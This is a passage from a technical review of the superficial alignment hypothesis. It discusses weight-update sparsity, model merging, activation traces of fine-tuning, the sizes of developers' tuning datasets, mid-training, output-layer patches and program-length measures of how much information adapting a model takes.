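Full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning also appears to leave most weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared public models before and after this stage in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025). They found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps.

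The changes were spread over nearly every matrix, and their rank was over 99% of the maximum possible. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs and let only the previously changed weights change, the new models scored slightly higher than the originals, so training the other weights had contributed little to the result.

The share of weights that changed seemed to depend more on the type of data than on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged. A preference-training method that usually changes few weights left only 7% to 8% unchanged when the data was unlike the model's own writing. These results fit Meng and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on another model's reasoning traces changed predictions much more widely than reinforcement learning did.

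But some of the weights that appear unchanged may have changed too little to record. Most of these models store weights in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains that rounding erases any change to a weight w smaller than roughly |w|/256. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so the change would show up only after about 26 steps in the same direction.

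Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% had the same BF16 value afterwards. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in four formats during one training run.

| Number format | Weights changed per step |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| FP16 | 2.43% |
| BF16 | 0.61% |
| 8-bit | 0.07% |

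These figures cover single training steps. Training software normally keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small changes can add up until they are large enough to alter the BF16 weights. Rounding therefore explains sparsity after one step better than it explains sparsity after thousands of steps.

Zhu and colleagues also questioned how Mukherjee and colleagues had counted unchanged weights. The earlier count excluded any change below 0.00001, so a weight of 0.0001 could change by 9% and still count as unchanged. With a test suited to BF16, Zhu and colleagues found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged, but many of the updates were less sparse than under the earlier count.

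When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They report that *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that it also mostly disappeared when the model stored its weights in 32 bits, although the model did no better at its task. Reinforcement learning usually uses a lower learning rate than supervised fine-tuning, so the learning rate may explain part of the contrast between them.

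Zhu and colleagues still think precision can't be the whole explanation, because the visible changes fall in similar places. They compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods. For any two runs, about 58% of the weights that either run changed in one block of the network were changed by both, compared with about 44% expected by chance. They argue that reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its current behavior and that the structure of the pretrained weights steers changes away from the dominant directions. Performance dropped markedly when they trained only the weights aligned with those directions, but training only other, smaller weights worked nearly as well as full training.

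The overlap is weaker evidence than that experiment. Small weights have a lower rounding threshold, so they would show changes first in every run even if training pushed all weights equally. The chance estimate doesn't account for this.

### Adding one model's difference to another

If the weight difference contains what tuning taught, adding it to another model might transfer the lesson without any training:

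new tuned model = other base model + (tuned model − its base model)

*Chat Vector* (2023) transfers chat tuning between languages by subtracting a base model's weights from those of its chat version and adding the difference to a copy of the base model further pretrained on another language. For example, if a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.52 in the chat version and 0.47 after further pretraining on Chinese text, adding the difference of 0.02 to 0.47 gives 0.49. Lin and colleagues (2025, not the group that built URIAL) transfer fine-tuning from one version of a model to another.

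Models need to share an origin for a weight change from one to work in another. Two networks trained separately may use weights in different positions for the same function, so a change that makes one more polite could have any effect on the other. Models that descend from the same base usually still use the same positions for the same functions.

Yu and colleagues tested a related method, adding two sets of weight differences to the same base model. All the models in this table come from Llama 2 13B.

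| Model | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM (chat) | 67.2% | 2.2% | 36.6% |
| WizardMath | not tested | 64.2% | not tested |
| Code Alpaca | not tested | not tested | 23.8% |
| Chat and math differences added | 67.0% | 66.3% | 28.7% |
| Math and code differences added | not tested | 64.7% | 8.5% |

The chat-and-math model kept nearly all of both models' main skills, which suggests that the two kinds of tuning made largely separate changes. This gives some support to the view that a chat manner is separable from other abilities. However, the merged model lost some coding ability, and a combination of the math and code models scored far below the code model on HumanEval. Using DARE first raised that score only to 10.4%. The chat model's 2.2% on GSM8K also probably understates its math ability, since Liu and colleagues report 22.7% for the untuned 13B base model with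 worked examples in the prompt.

### Small changes with large effects

A sparse or compressible change can still alter a model deeply. Suppose a unit in the network adds up 4,096 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, with weights of about 0.02 and random signs. Its total is typically about 1.3 above or below zero. If tuning then changes one weight in ten by 0.002, always with the same sign as its input, the average change per weight is only 1% of the weight's size, but the total rises by about 0.8, and many layers can then build on that shift.

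Changing every weight can also have no effect on a model's behavior. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues rotated some of a model's weight matrices, which altered the individual numbers but left the model's behavior the same. Counting the changed weights would greatly overstate how much the model had changed.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that neither the size nor the sparsity of the weight changes consistently predicted how much a model forgot during fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on math, science questions and tool use, then measured how much its performance dropped on unrelated tests. Supervised fine-tuning caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning at the same level of new skill. The KL divergence between the tuned and original models' outputs on the new task, which measures how much their probabilities differ, was a better predictor. It explained 71% of the variation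 in forgetting across the language models, and 96% in a small image-recognition network.

### Traces in the activations

Researchers can also look for the effects of tuning in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 narrowly tuned models. Some had been trained on false facts about baking, and others had been trained to give risky financial advice, which also made them broadly misaligned. The researchers ran each model and its untuned version on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

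They then translated these differences into words. For the model trained on risky financial advice, the top results included "stocks", "options" and "investments", although the text wasn't about finance. When they added the difference back in while the model wrote, it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

To check that they weren't reading too much into the words, the researchers gave the results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. It identified the general purpose more than twice as well, and the specific details over 30 times as well, as a version of GPT-5 that could only chat with the models.

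The trace shows that narrow tuning affects how a model processes text on any subject, but it may be mainly overfitting to what the examples have in common. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the tuning data mostly removed the trace, though in some cases the model then learned the intended behavior less well. The researchers warn that narrowly tuned models may not represent chat models well, so a varied set such as LIMA's might not leave such an obvious trace.

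In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) tuned the assistant version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four more ordinary tasks: logical inference, school math, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. Each task had 2,000 examples except tool calling, which had 50. The activations before and after tuning always had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model to split the activations into features. The similarity of these features fell as low as 0.557 in a late layer after tuning on logical inference.

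Even at a similarity of 0.96, two vectors of equal length are 16 degrees apart, and the difference between them is 28% as long as either one. The low similarity between features may exaggerate the change, because a feature switches on only above a threshold, so a small shift can turn it on or off.

Chopra also reports that tuning disturbed features unrelated to the task, such as programming features after training on inference, and that safety training affected early layers more than late ones. Both findings rest on very few features. In the inference model's late layer, 40% of the disturbed features concerned code, but this was only four out of ten. For safety training, he counted 30 disturbed features in the early layer and 10 in the late one, but the method selected ten for each unusual direction of change, so the counts reflect three directions in the early layer and one in the late layer.

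## How much tuning data developers of released models use

Most developers use far more than 1,000 examples to turn a base model into an assistant, although they could save a lot of work if 1,000 were enough to make a good one. Their technical reports are observational evidence, since they show what developers did, and sometimes why, but rarely what would have happened with less data.

### Fine-tuning sets from 2022 to 2026

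The numbers for InstructGPT, the first entry in the table, come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The later entries come from Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), Ai2's *Tulu 3*, Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) and Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026). The DeepSeek figure comes from Muennighoff and colleagues and is for a model trained on R1's output.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning data | What it was meant to teach |
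|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 13,000 prompts with answers | Following customers' requests |
| Llama 2 Chat | 27,540 examples | Helpful and safe conversation |
| Tülu 3 | 939,344 examples | Math, code, chat, safety, factual knowledge, other languages, precise instructions |
| DeepSeek model trained on R1's output | About 800,000 examples | Long reasoning |
| SmolLM3 | 1.8 billion tokens | Math, code, tool use and six languages, with and without long reasoning |
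| Motif 3 | 33 million tokens per weight update | Instructions, reasoning, code, knowledge, multi-step tasks with tools |

SmolLM3 has only three billion parameters, but its fine-tuning set is 2,400 times as large as LIMA's. Motif 3's developers use 44 times as much text as LIMA for a single update.

Most of the extra data covers skills that LIMA barely included. More than a third of Tülu 3's examples are math problems, and another 15% are about code. General conversation, safety, knowledge and other languages have between 100,000 and 117,000 examples each. About 30,000 more train the model to follow exact constraints, such as writing three paragraphs.

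Meta's account of Llama 2, which cites LIMA, comes closest to supporting it. Meta set aside millions of examples from outside sources and got notably better results with fewer, better examples from its own annotators. It decided that tens of thousands were enough and collected 27,540. That count leaves out the public instruction data Meta used to start instruction tuning. The passage gives no scores for the two versions, and the smaller set was also the better one, so the improvement doesn't show that quantity was unimportant.

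Meta had another reason to stop collecting written examples. When the developers checked 180 examples, the tuned model's answers were often as good as the annotators' own, so more answers of that standard would probably have taught it little. They put more effort into RLHF instead and collected over 1.4 million human comparisons between pairs of answers, about 50 for every written example, so Llama 2 Chat used little tuning data only if RLHF is excluded. The reward models trained on these comparisons were still improving as the data grew.

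The number of fine-tuning examples is an even poorer measure of the total amount of tuning in recent models. Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's site about AI models, outlines two recipes from early 2026. The developers of GLM-5 followed supervised fine-tuning with separate rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, tool use, and general behavior. The developers of Kimi K2.5 fine-tuned it on text alone, then used reinforcement learning on text and images together.

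Even a large tuning set is small compared with the pretraining data. *OLMoTrace* (2025), which describes a tool for finding phrases from a model's output in its training data, lists 1.6 billion tokens of post-training data for OLMo 2 32B Instruct out of 4.6 trillion tokens in total, or about 0.035%. This doesn't prove that post-training has little effect, and the same caveat applies to OpenAI's early argument from compute.

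### What happened when developers removed data

An *ablation* is an experiment that removes one component and measures what changes. Ai2 published several ablations for the fine-tuning stage of Tülu 3, using Llama 3.1 8B as the base model.

One of them removed synthetic examples for math, code and precise instructions, labeled "synthetic skill examples" in the table. To vary these examples, Ai2 had GPT-4o write problems to suit short descriptions of imaginary people. WildChat is a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

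| Data removed | Average of all tests | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| WildChat | 58.9 | 75.8 | 31.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 |
| Safety examples | 58.0 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 |
| Synthetic skill examples | 58.6 | 76.8 | 30.1 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
| Math examples | 58.2 | 64.1 | 23.5 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 |

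In *Tulu 3*, removing a kind of data mostly hurt the skill it was meant to teach. Removing the math examples made the set about a third smaller, but the model was still nearly as good at everything except math. The differences in average score are probably not due to chance, because five training runs with different random seeds varied by only 0.3 points. The paper lists GSM8K among the tests on which removing the synthetic examples lowered scores, but the GSM8K score rose from 76.2 to 76.8.

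These results suggest that the set is large partly because it covers many skills. They don't show how many examples each skill needs, since Ai2 removed whole categories. A thousand safety examples might have done nearly as well as 111,000.

Ai2 also trained on smaller samples with the same mix of data. The average score rose with sample size up to the full set, with large gains on GSM8K, while the TruthfulQA score fell. This is the best evidence in these recipes that more examples of the same kinds still help. But with Ai2's usual two passes in batches of 128, the full set gives about 14,700 weight updates and a tenth of it about 1,470. If the smaller samples also got two passes, undertraining could explain some of the difference, as in several studies of small datasets.

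Ai2 chose these datasets because they raised scores on the same tests, so it is not surprising that removing them lowered the scores.

The choice of base model affected MATH scores more than all the math examples in the tuning data did. With the full Tülu 3 set, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4, and Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, which had extra math in its pretraining, scored 56.4. Removing the math examples lowered Llama's score by only 8 points. This supports the claim that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, although it's less clear what "pretraining" means for recent models.

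Supervised fine-tuning also did little to improve the kind of quality that LIMA's judges assessed. After fine-tuning on nearly a million examples, Tülu 3 8B had a length-controlled win rate of 12.4% on AlpacaEval 2. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers raised this to 33.5%.

### Why the sets are so large

Developers' tuning datasets are large partly because they cover many kinds of tasks, and the need to cover rare requests may explain more of their size. Suppose one request in 10,000 is of a kind that needs its own example. A random set of 1,000 examples has a 90% chance of containing none of that kind, while a set as large as Tülu 3's would contain about 94. A service that gets ten million requests a day would receive about a thousand such requests. Failures on them would barely affect an average score on a few hundred test prompts.

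This matters only if the model can't work out the right behavior from other examples. LIMA's developers had to notice that it struggled with structured answers before they could fix the problem with six examples. Motif 3's developers made searching for such problems part of their method. They trained a preliminary model, looked for the decisions that had led it to fail at multi-step tasks, and generated related examples with corrected actions. Then they went back to the pretrained model and tuned it on all the data.

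Developers probably also use more examples because examples have become cheaper. Meta paid people to write Llama 2's examples, so each addition had to be worth the expense. Ai2 could generate another 50,000 math problems with GPT-4o, and it lists low cost as an advantage of synthetic data. Hugging Face used Qwen3-32B to generate reasoning traces for subjects where public ones were scarce, such as everyday conversation. When examples are this cheap, even a gain of half a point can justify adding another 100,000, so a large dataset may be useful without being necessary.

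Developers may also aim for a familiar number of prompts out of habit, without checking whether fewer would do, but this is harder to test. Lambert describes a million prompts as a rough industry norm for instruction tuning. Tülu 3's scores rose as its dataset grew, which suggests that the dataset's size isn't only a matter of habit. Ai2 stopped at 939,344 prompts because it had set aside the rest for preference training, not because the gains had run out.

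We can't tell from a released model's recipe which of these explanations are correct, because all of them predict a large tuning set. Tülu 3's set has 34 times as many examples as Meta's annotators wrote for Llama 2, but the two models also differ in their base model, the skills covered, the source of the answers and later training. A useful ablation would tune one base model on sets of different sizes, keep the mix of examples and the number of weight updates the same, and count rare failures as well as average scores.

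### Instruction data inside pretraining

Another problem with recent experiments on small tuning sets is that the "base" model may already have seen millions of instruction examples. Many developers now finish pretraining with *mid-training*, a shorter stage with more carefully chosen data.

*Olmo 3* (2025) documents this in unusual detail. Ai2 first trained these open models on 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and similar text, then on 100 billion tokens of the following mixture. Each figure is the total for the datasets in that group.

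| Mid-training data | Tokens | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 fine-tuning examples | 1.1 billion | 1.45 million |
| Flan instruction examples | 5.0 billion | 14.8 million |
| Reasoning traces and similar data | 8.3 billion | 3.3 million |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9 billion | 128 million |
| Synthetic math | 19.2 billion | 35 million |
| Code | 20.0 billion | 28 million |
| Web pages and scientific papers | 32.4 billion | 25 million |

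Olmo 3 Base was trained on more Tülu 3 examples than Tülu 3 was, because Ai2 also used examples that it had filtered out of the final Tülu set. Ai2 separated the messages with blank lines instead of the special markers that chat models use. A developer who later tuned this model on 1,000 examples would still have to train it to use those markers, but the model would already have been trained on many examples of answering requests. Ai2 says it included the instruction data and reasoning traces to prepare the model for later tuning.

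Some of the math data was also close to the tests. For each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, Ai2 generated 100 similar ones, with solutions in code and conversational English. In a short trial, this data raised the MATH score by 13.2 points. When a small tuning set later "unlocks" math in such a model, the model may have already learned it from exercises designed for a very similar test.

Hugging Face also added instruction and reasoning data to the last stage of SmolLM3's pretraining, then trained the model for four passes over 35 billion tokens of reasoning traces, all before supervised fine-tuning. Those traces included the 1.2 million examples from OpenThoughts, which Guha and colleagues had used for fine-tuning, so whether the examples count as tuning data depends on the recipe.

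Motif 3's pretraining data includes a public NVIDIA collection called Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1. *EngGPT2* (2026), whose developers also used the collection, describes it as synthetic instruction data designed for supervised fine-tuning, with code, math, general questions and reasoning problems. It makes up nearly 7% of the data mix in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), whose developers repeat its three parts between three and six times. Motif 3's developers kept reasoning data below 5% of pretraining so that it wouldn't dominate the base model's behavior. That limit still allows almost 625 billion tokens of reasoning data, since pretraining used 12.5 trillion tokens.

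These practices weaken recent evidence for the small-data claim. If a thousand examples turn a model like Olmo 3 Base into an assistant, that shows only that they are enough for a model already trained on about 16 million other instruction examples. The same doubt applies to s1 and LIMO, which started from models already tuned as assistants. Hewitt and colleagues' OLMo 7B results are less open to this doubt, because Ai2 had not deliberately put instruction data into that earlier model.

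Researchers could measure the effect by mid-training two copies of a model, one with instruction data and one without, then tuning both on the same 1,000 examples. Ai2 ran part of this test when it tuned and tested models mid-trained on several trial mixtures. It reports that mid-training improved results after fine-tuning, but the mixtures differed in more than their instruction data.

### Lambert's view

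Nathan Lambert, first author of *Tulu 3*, explains his objections to the superficial alignment hypothesis in the 2025 Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. He does think that post-training mostly brings out what a base model already contains. He compares the base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team brings to the start of the season. The team then spends the year working on aerodynamics and other systems, and often gains more speed from that work than from the next year's chassis.

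Lambert agrees with LIMA that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and improve its results on AlpacaEval or Chatbot Arena. But he argues that these gains don't always carry over to harder abilities, and says this is why Meta wouldn't train its chat models on LIMA's data alone. He has the same reservation about LIMO and, to a lesser extent, s1, which he sees as mainly about a method. He also objects to calling training that improves reasoning "superficial".

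Lambert thinks the main argument against elicitation is that very large datasets teach specific skills. His example is OpenMathInstruct 2, where math scores improved as the dataset grew to 14.3 million examples. He answers that most of the gain came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can now reach much higher scores. Counting only problems somewhat understates the data used in reinforcement learning, because the model makes many attempts at each one. A 1,000-step run at Motif 3's largest batch size of 1,152 attempts would produce over a million attempts. Lambert accepts that tuning can teach new skills, but he finds it hard to tell when a skill is new and thinks it is usually safer to assume that the model encountered it in pretraining.

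Vergara-Browne and colleagues group Lambert with Raghavendra and colleagues as critics who expect performance to level off quickly if a model already has the knowledge for a task. This only partly describes Lambert's essay. He points to skills that need more than a small dataset, but he also says that most of the improvement comes early, and his objection to the word "superficial" doesn't depend on how many examples a skill needs.

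Lambert also counts mid-training as part of post-training. By his definition, the 1.45 million Tülu examples in Olmo 3 Base's mid-training data are tuning data, so the model is a poor test of whether 1,000 examples are enough. Someone who counts mid-training as pretraining could tune the same model on 1,000 examples and report that almost all of its knowledge had come from pretraining.

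## What "superficial" means, and measuring it in bits

Where pretraining ends is partly a matter of definition, and so is what counts as a superficial change. Zhou and colleagues didn't say how small a change has to be, or in what respect. Researchers have since used at least five tests:

- A few examples are enough to adapt the model.
- Training has to change only a few parameters.
- A prompt can adapt the model without changing any weights.
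- Performance stops improving after a small amount of tuning.
- Retraining only the model's last layer works as well as full tuning.

These tests can disagree about the same skill. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen2.5 model with about eight billion parameters to 91% on the school math problems in GSM8K, training only 13 parameters (26 bytes). Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. This is about as superficial as training can be if "superficial" means changing few parameters, but tuning for school math is not superficial under the last-layer test. The model also had little left to learn, since *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (David, Caillon and Allauzen, 2026) measured 77.6% for Qwen2.5-7B before any tuning.

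### Retraining only the output layer

A language model passes the text so far through dozens of layers, which produce a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. The output layer is a single matrix W that turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × h

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin et al., 2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from changes to its last step alone. The earlier layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, stay the same.

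They added a trainable matrix ΔW to the base model's W and trained it to bring the base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the tuned model's. This is *distillation*, in which one model learns from another's predictions. They chose it over training on written answers so that any improvement would come from what the tuned model had learned, not from new data. The training questions, about 3,100, came from the same four datasets as the test questions.

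In the table, "patched" means the base model with ΔW. The share recovered is the patched model's gain divided by the tuned model's gain. For Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, this is (14.0 − 3.7) / (23.0 − 3.7), or 53%.

| Model | GSM8K: base / patched / tuned | Share recovered, GSM8K | Share recovered, TruthfulQA | Share recovered, avoiding harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.7 / 14.0 / 23.0% | 53% | 94% | 100% |
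| Llama 2 13B | 6.6 / 22.6 / 32.4% | 62% | 67% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.4 / 27.7 / 44.0% | 25% | 74% | 93% |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8 / 67.0 / 72.3% | 38% | 74% | 100% |

The last two columns are rough because each test had only 100 questions. Still, the patch recovered nearly all of the safety training and much less of the math. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely, but not entirely, superficial.

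In one of their examples, the patched model set out its working but didn't add correctly. A customer buys three kinds of pastry, and the base model only added up the prices per dozen. The patched model began "To find the total cost" and worked out the three subtotals correctly, but then wrote that $204 + $160 + $330 = $894. The tuned model got the correct total, $694.

The safety part of the patch also worked on other models. One version uses only the base model's token scores, so it can be attached to a related model. After fine-tuning made Llama 2 7B Chat give harmful answers to 96% of harmful requests, attaching the patch reduced this to 8% and lowered the model's MMLU score by only one point.

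The output-layer test is a reasonable way to examine where tuning changes the model, but a poor measure of how much. Llama 2 7B's output matrix is 32,000 by 4,096, so the patch can have 131 million entries, far more than many LoRA adapters. The patch can also affect the model's reasoning indirectly, because every token the model writes goes back through all the layers, so a better start to an answer can improve the steps that follow. The share of the math gain that the patch misses may partly reflect too little training, since only 1,000 of the training questions were math problems.

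### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead ask how much information it takes to adapt a model, wherever the change happens. They define a task as a range of possible inputs, each with a probability, and a rule for scoring the answers. In GSM8K the inputs are math problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The task's *complexity* at performance δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on average:

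C(task, δ) = length of the shortest program with an average score of at least δ

The program has to contain everything it needs. *Conditional complexity*, written C(task, δ | model), is the same except that the program can also read a model's weights, which don't count towards its length. The difference is the information that the model contains about the task:

information = C(task, δ) − C(task, δ | model)

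Suppose the task is to name the capitals of 195 countries. Without a model, a program that gets them all right has to contain the names, which come to about 1,600 letters, or 12,800 bits before compression. If the program can use a model whose weights encode the capitals, it can be a short prompt of perhaps 300 bits that shows the form of the answer. The model then contains about 12,500 bits of information about this task. If a country has moved its capital since pretraining, the program also has to include the new name.

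This definition extends *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A million copies of the letter "a" have low complexity because a one-line loop can print them, while a million random letters have high complexity. Vergara-Browne and colleagues adapted the idea to tasks with any number of inputs and to scores below 100%.

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks require a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. The usual arguments for the hypothesis are that a pretrained model can be adapted to a task with few examples, by changing few parameters, or with a prompt. Each of these methods is a way to find a short program.

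### Prompts, examples and adapters as programs

In the experiments, a program is a Python script plus a file of the data it needs. Its length is the combined size of the script and the file, not counting standard software libraries.

For a prompt, the file contains the prompt's text, compressed with the model itself. The compression method, arithmetic coding, uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10. The earlier made-up answer "It's Paris", whose three tokens had probabilities of 0.02, 0.80 and 0.05, would take 5.6 + 0.3 + 4.3 = 10.2 bits, or 10.3 before rounding each term. This is the fine-tuning loss, but in bits and summed over the tokens instead of averaged.

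A program can also contain compressed training examples. It decompresses a batch, trains the model on it, and uses the updated model to decompress the next batch. As the model learns the task, each new batch takes fewer bits to encode. Excess description length, a measure proposed by Donoway and colleagues, counts only the information that helps the model with new examples. If the training answers were random, the program would therefore be long, but its excess description length would be about zero.

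For an adapter such as LoRA, the file contains the trained parameters, usually at 16 bits each. Morris and colleagues' 13 parameters would take 208 bits. The script would be much longer, since Vergara-Browne and colleagues' LoRA script takes 8,376 bits.

### How many bits the models needed

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B and the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3 on GSM8K, English-to-French translation and the instruction-following test IFEval. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference version, on a scale of 0 to 100.

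Most of the experiments used each model from the end of its first training stage, before mid-training. Olmo 3 had therefore not yet trained on the millions of instruction examples its developers added later, which makes these experiments a cleaner test than most recent ones with small datasets.

| Model and test | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
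| Olmo 3 32B, GSM8K | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, translation | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.43 BLEU |
| Olmo 3 7B, GSM8K | 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) | 67.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B, IFEval | 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3, GSM8K | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4% |

Without adaptation, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, and Olmo 3 7B scored 22.63 BLEU. The last three rows show roughly where the scores stopped rising.

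Prompts generally gave the best results among the shortest programs, training on a few examples among medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest. If the 4,358-bit program is a prompt, 3,704 of its bits are the script. That leaves 654 bits, or about 82 bytes, for the compressed prompt, which is very little information for a gain of more than 40 points.

Donoway and colleagues offer an explanation for such large effects. If a model already has several ways of responding and training only has to select one, a single example may be enough. Choosing one of 1,024 existing behaviors takes 10 bits, however complicated the behavior is.

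Raising the score further, from 72.2% to 78.4%, required a program 275 times as long, and even much longer programs did not improve it substantially.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. A randomly initialized Olmo 3 7B never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K with any program, so pretraining was essential. Post-training raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) added little to the score. They take this as evidence that post-training makes high scores easier to reach.

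### Replies to earlier critics

Raghavendra and colleagues objected that accuracy keeps rising with more examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that gaining the last few points of accuracy on a task may take any amount of information. Olmo 3 32B can reach 72.2% with a tiny program even if reaching 95% would take an enormous one.

Their reply to BitDelta is that even one bit per weight is far too many. SmolLM3 has three billion weights, while the entire compressed GSM8K training set takes about 30 million bits, a hundredth as much. (The paper says that BitDelta's results "understate" the information added by fine-tuning, but these figures imply the opposite.)

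They also tried Chen and colleagues' approach on Olmo 3 7B and found that training only the output layer gave programs that were neither short nor accurate. They see no reason to limit "superficial" to knowledge that a single matrix can extract. But the two groups are partly answering different questions. A short prompt affects the computation in every layer, so it can be superficial when measured in bits but not in Chen and colleagues' sense.

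### Problems with the estimates

No general procedure can calculate the length of the shortest program. Researchers can only find a program that works and conclude that the shortest one is no longer than that. The short programs in the table are therefore solid evidence, but the long ones may be long only because nobody has found a better method.

The 6.2-gigabyte program for SmolLM3 is almost certainly much longer than necessary. Three billion weights at 16 bits each come to 48 billion bits, so the program evidently contains the complete set of tuned weights. Such a program doesn't need the pretrained model, so its length doesn't measure how much that model helps. A program that stored the training data and repeated the training run exactly would produce the same weights. That data takes only 30 million bits, or about 4 megabytes, by Vergara-Browne and colleagues' count.

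Counting 16 bits for every number in an adapter also overstates how much information it holds. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models could store only 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter. David and colleagues compressed trained adapters as far as they could while keeping 90% of the improvement in loss on held-out examples. For math training on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.41 bits per number was enough. The same data took 1.03 bits per number on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model with extra math pretraining. The number of bits needed therefore depends on the model as well as the data, which supports measuring complexity relative to a particular model.

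David and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on math questions paired with explanations from other questions, which cut its GSM8K score from 77.6% to 23.7%. Compressing the resulting adapter raised the score to 82.9%, above the untuned model's. The extra information in a longer program may therefore be harmful rather than useful.

The lengths also leave out the work of finding the program. Each adapter was trained on the full dataset for its task, which for math had 395,000 examples, but only the finished adapter counts towards the length. This is legitimate for measuring how much information the model needs. But a developer can't infer from the length how many examples to collect, so a short adapter is weak evidence for the small-data claim. Programs that contain their own training examples are better evidence.

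Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't measure how long a program would have to be without a pretrained model, because finding a short one is too difficult. They instead assume their tasks are complex. This is very plausible for school math, but it is less clear that it holds for all of IFEval, since a randomly initialized Olmo 3 7B could reach 26.6% on it. Some of IFEval's rules, such as a ban on commas, are easy to obey without understanding the request.

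The results after post-training are the hardest to interpret because the developers of both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in that stage. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain why such short programs were enough after post-training. They repeated the comparison on translation and e-SNLI, a test of logical inference, but give those results only as curves.

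A deeper problem is that the program would also become shorter if post-training had *taught* the model the task. In the capitals example, if the model didn't know the answers, training it on the list would shorten the program from about 12,800 bits to 300 by moving the information into the weights. A drop in complexity therefore doesn't show whether post-training elicited an existing ability or taught a new one.

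When Donoway and colleagues first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, the information it needed to learn a related task fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The later training looked like elicitation only because they had already taught the model that skill.

### Can the hypothesis still be refuted?

The formal version is much clearer than the original, but it is hard to disprove. It says that *many* useful tasks need only a *relatively small* program to reach a *relatively high* score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no threshold for program size or score because they see no principled way to choose one. A single task that needs a long program wouldn't refute the claim, and a skeptic usually can't prove that a task needs one.

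One exception is recalling 10,000 random seven-digit codes generated after pretraining. Each code carries about 23 bits, so a perfect score takes around 230,000 bits whatever the model learned earlier. Tasks like this show that some knowledge has to come from later training, which nobody doubts, but they don't contradict a claim about many other tasks.

Supporters of the hypothesis could make it testable by choosing the tasks and thresholds in advance. They might predict, for example, that a program of under 100 kilobytes will bring a pretrained model within five points of its post-trained version on at least eight of ten named tests. Failing to find such a program wouldn't disprove the prediction, but after a serious search it would be good evidence against it.

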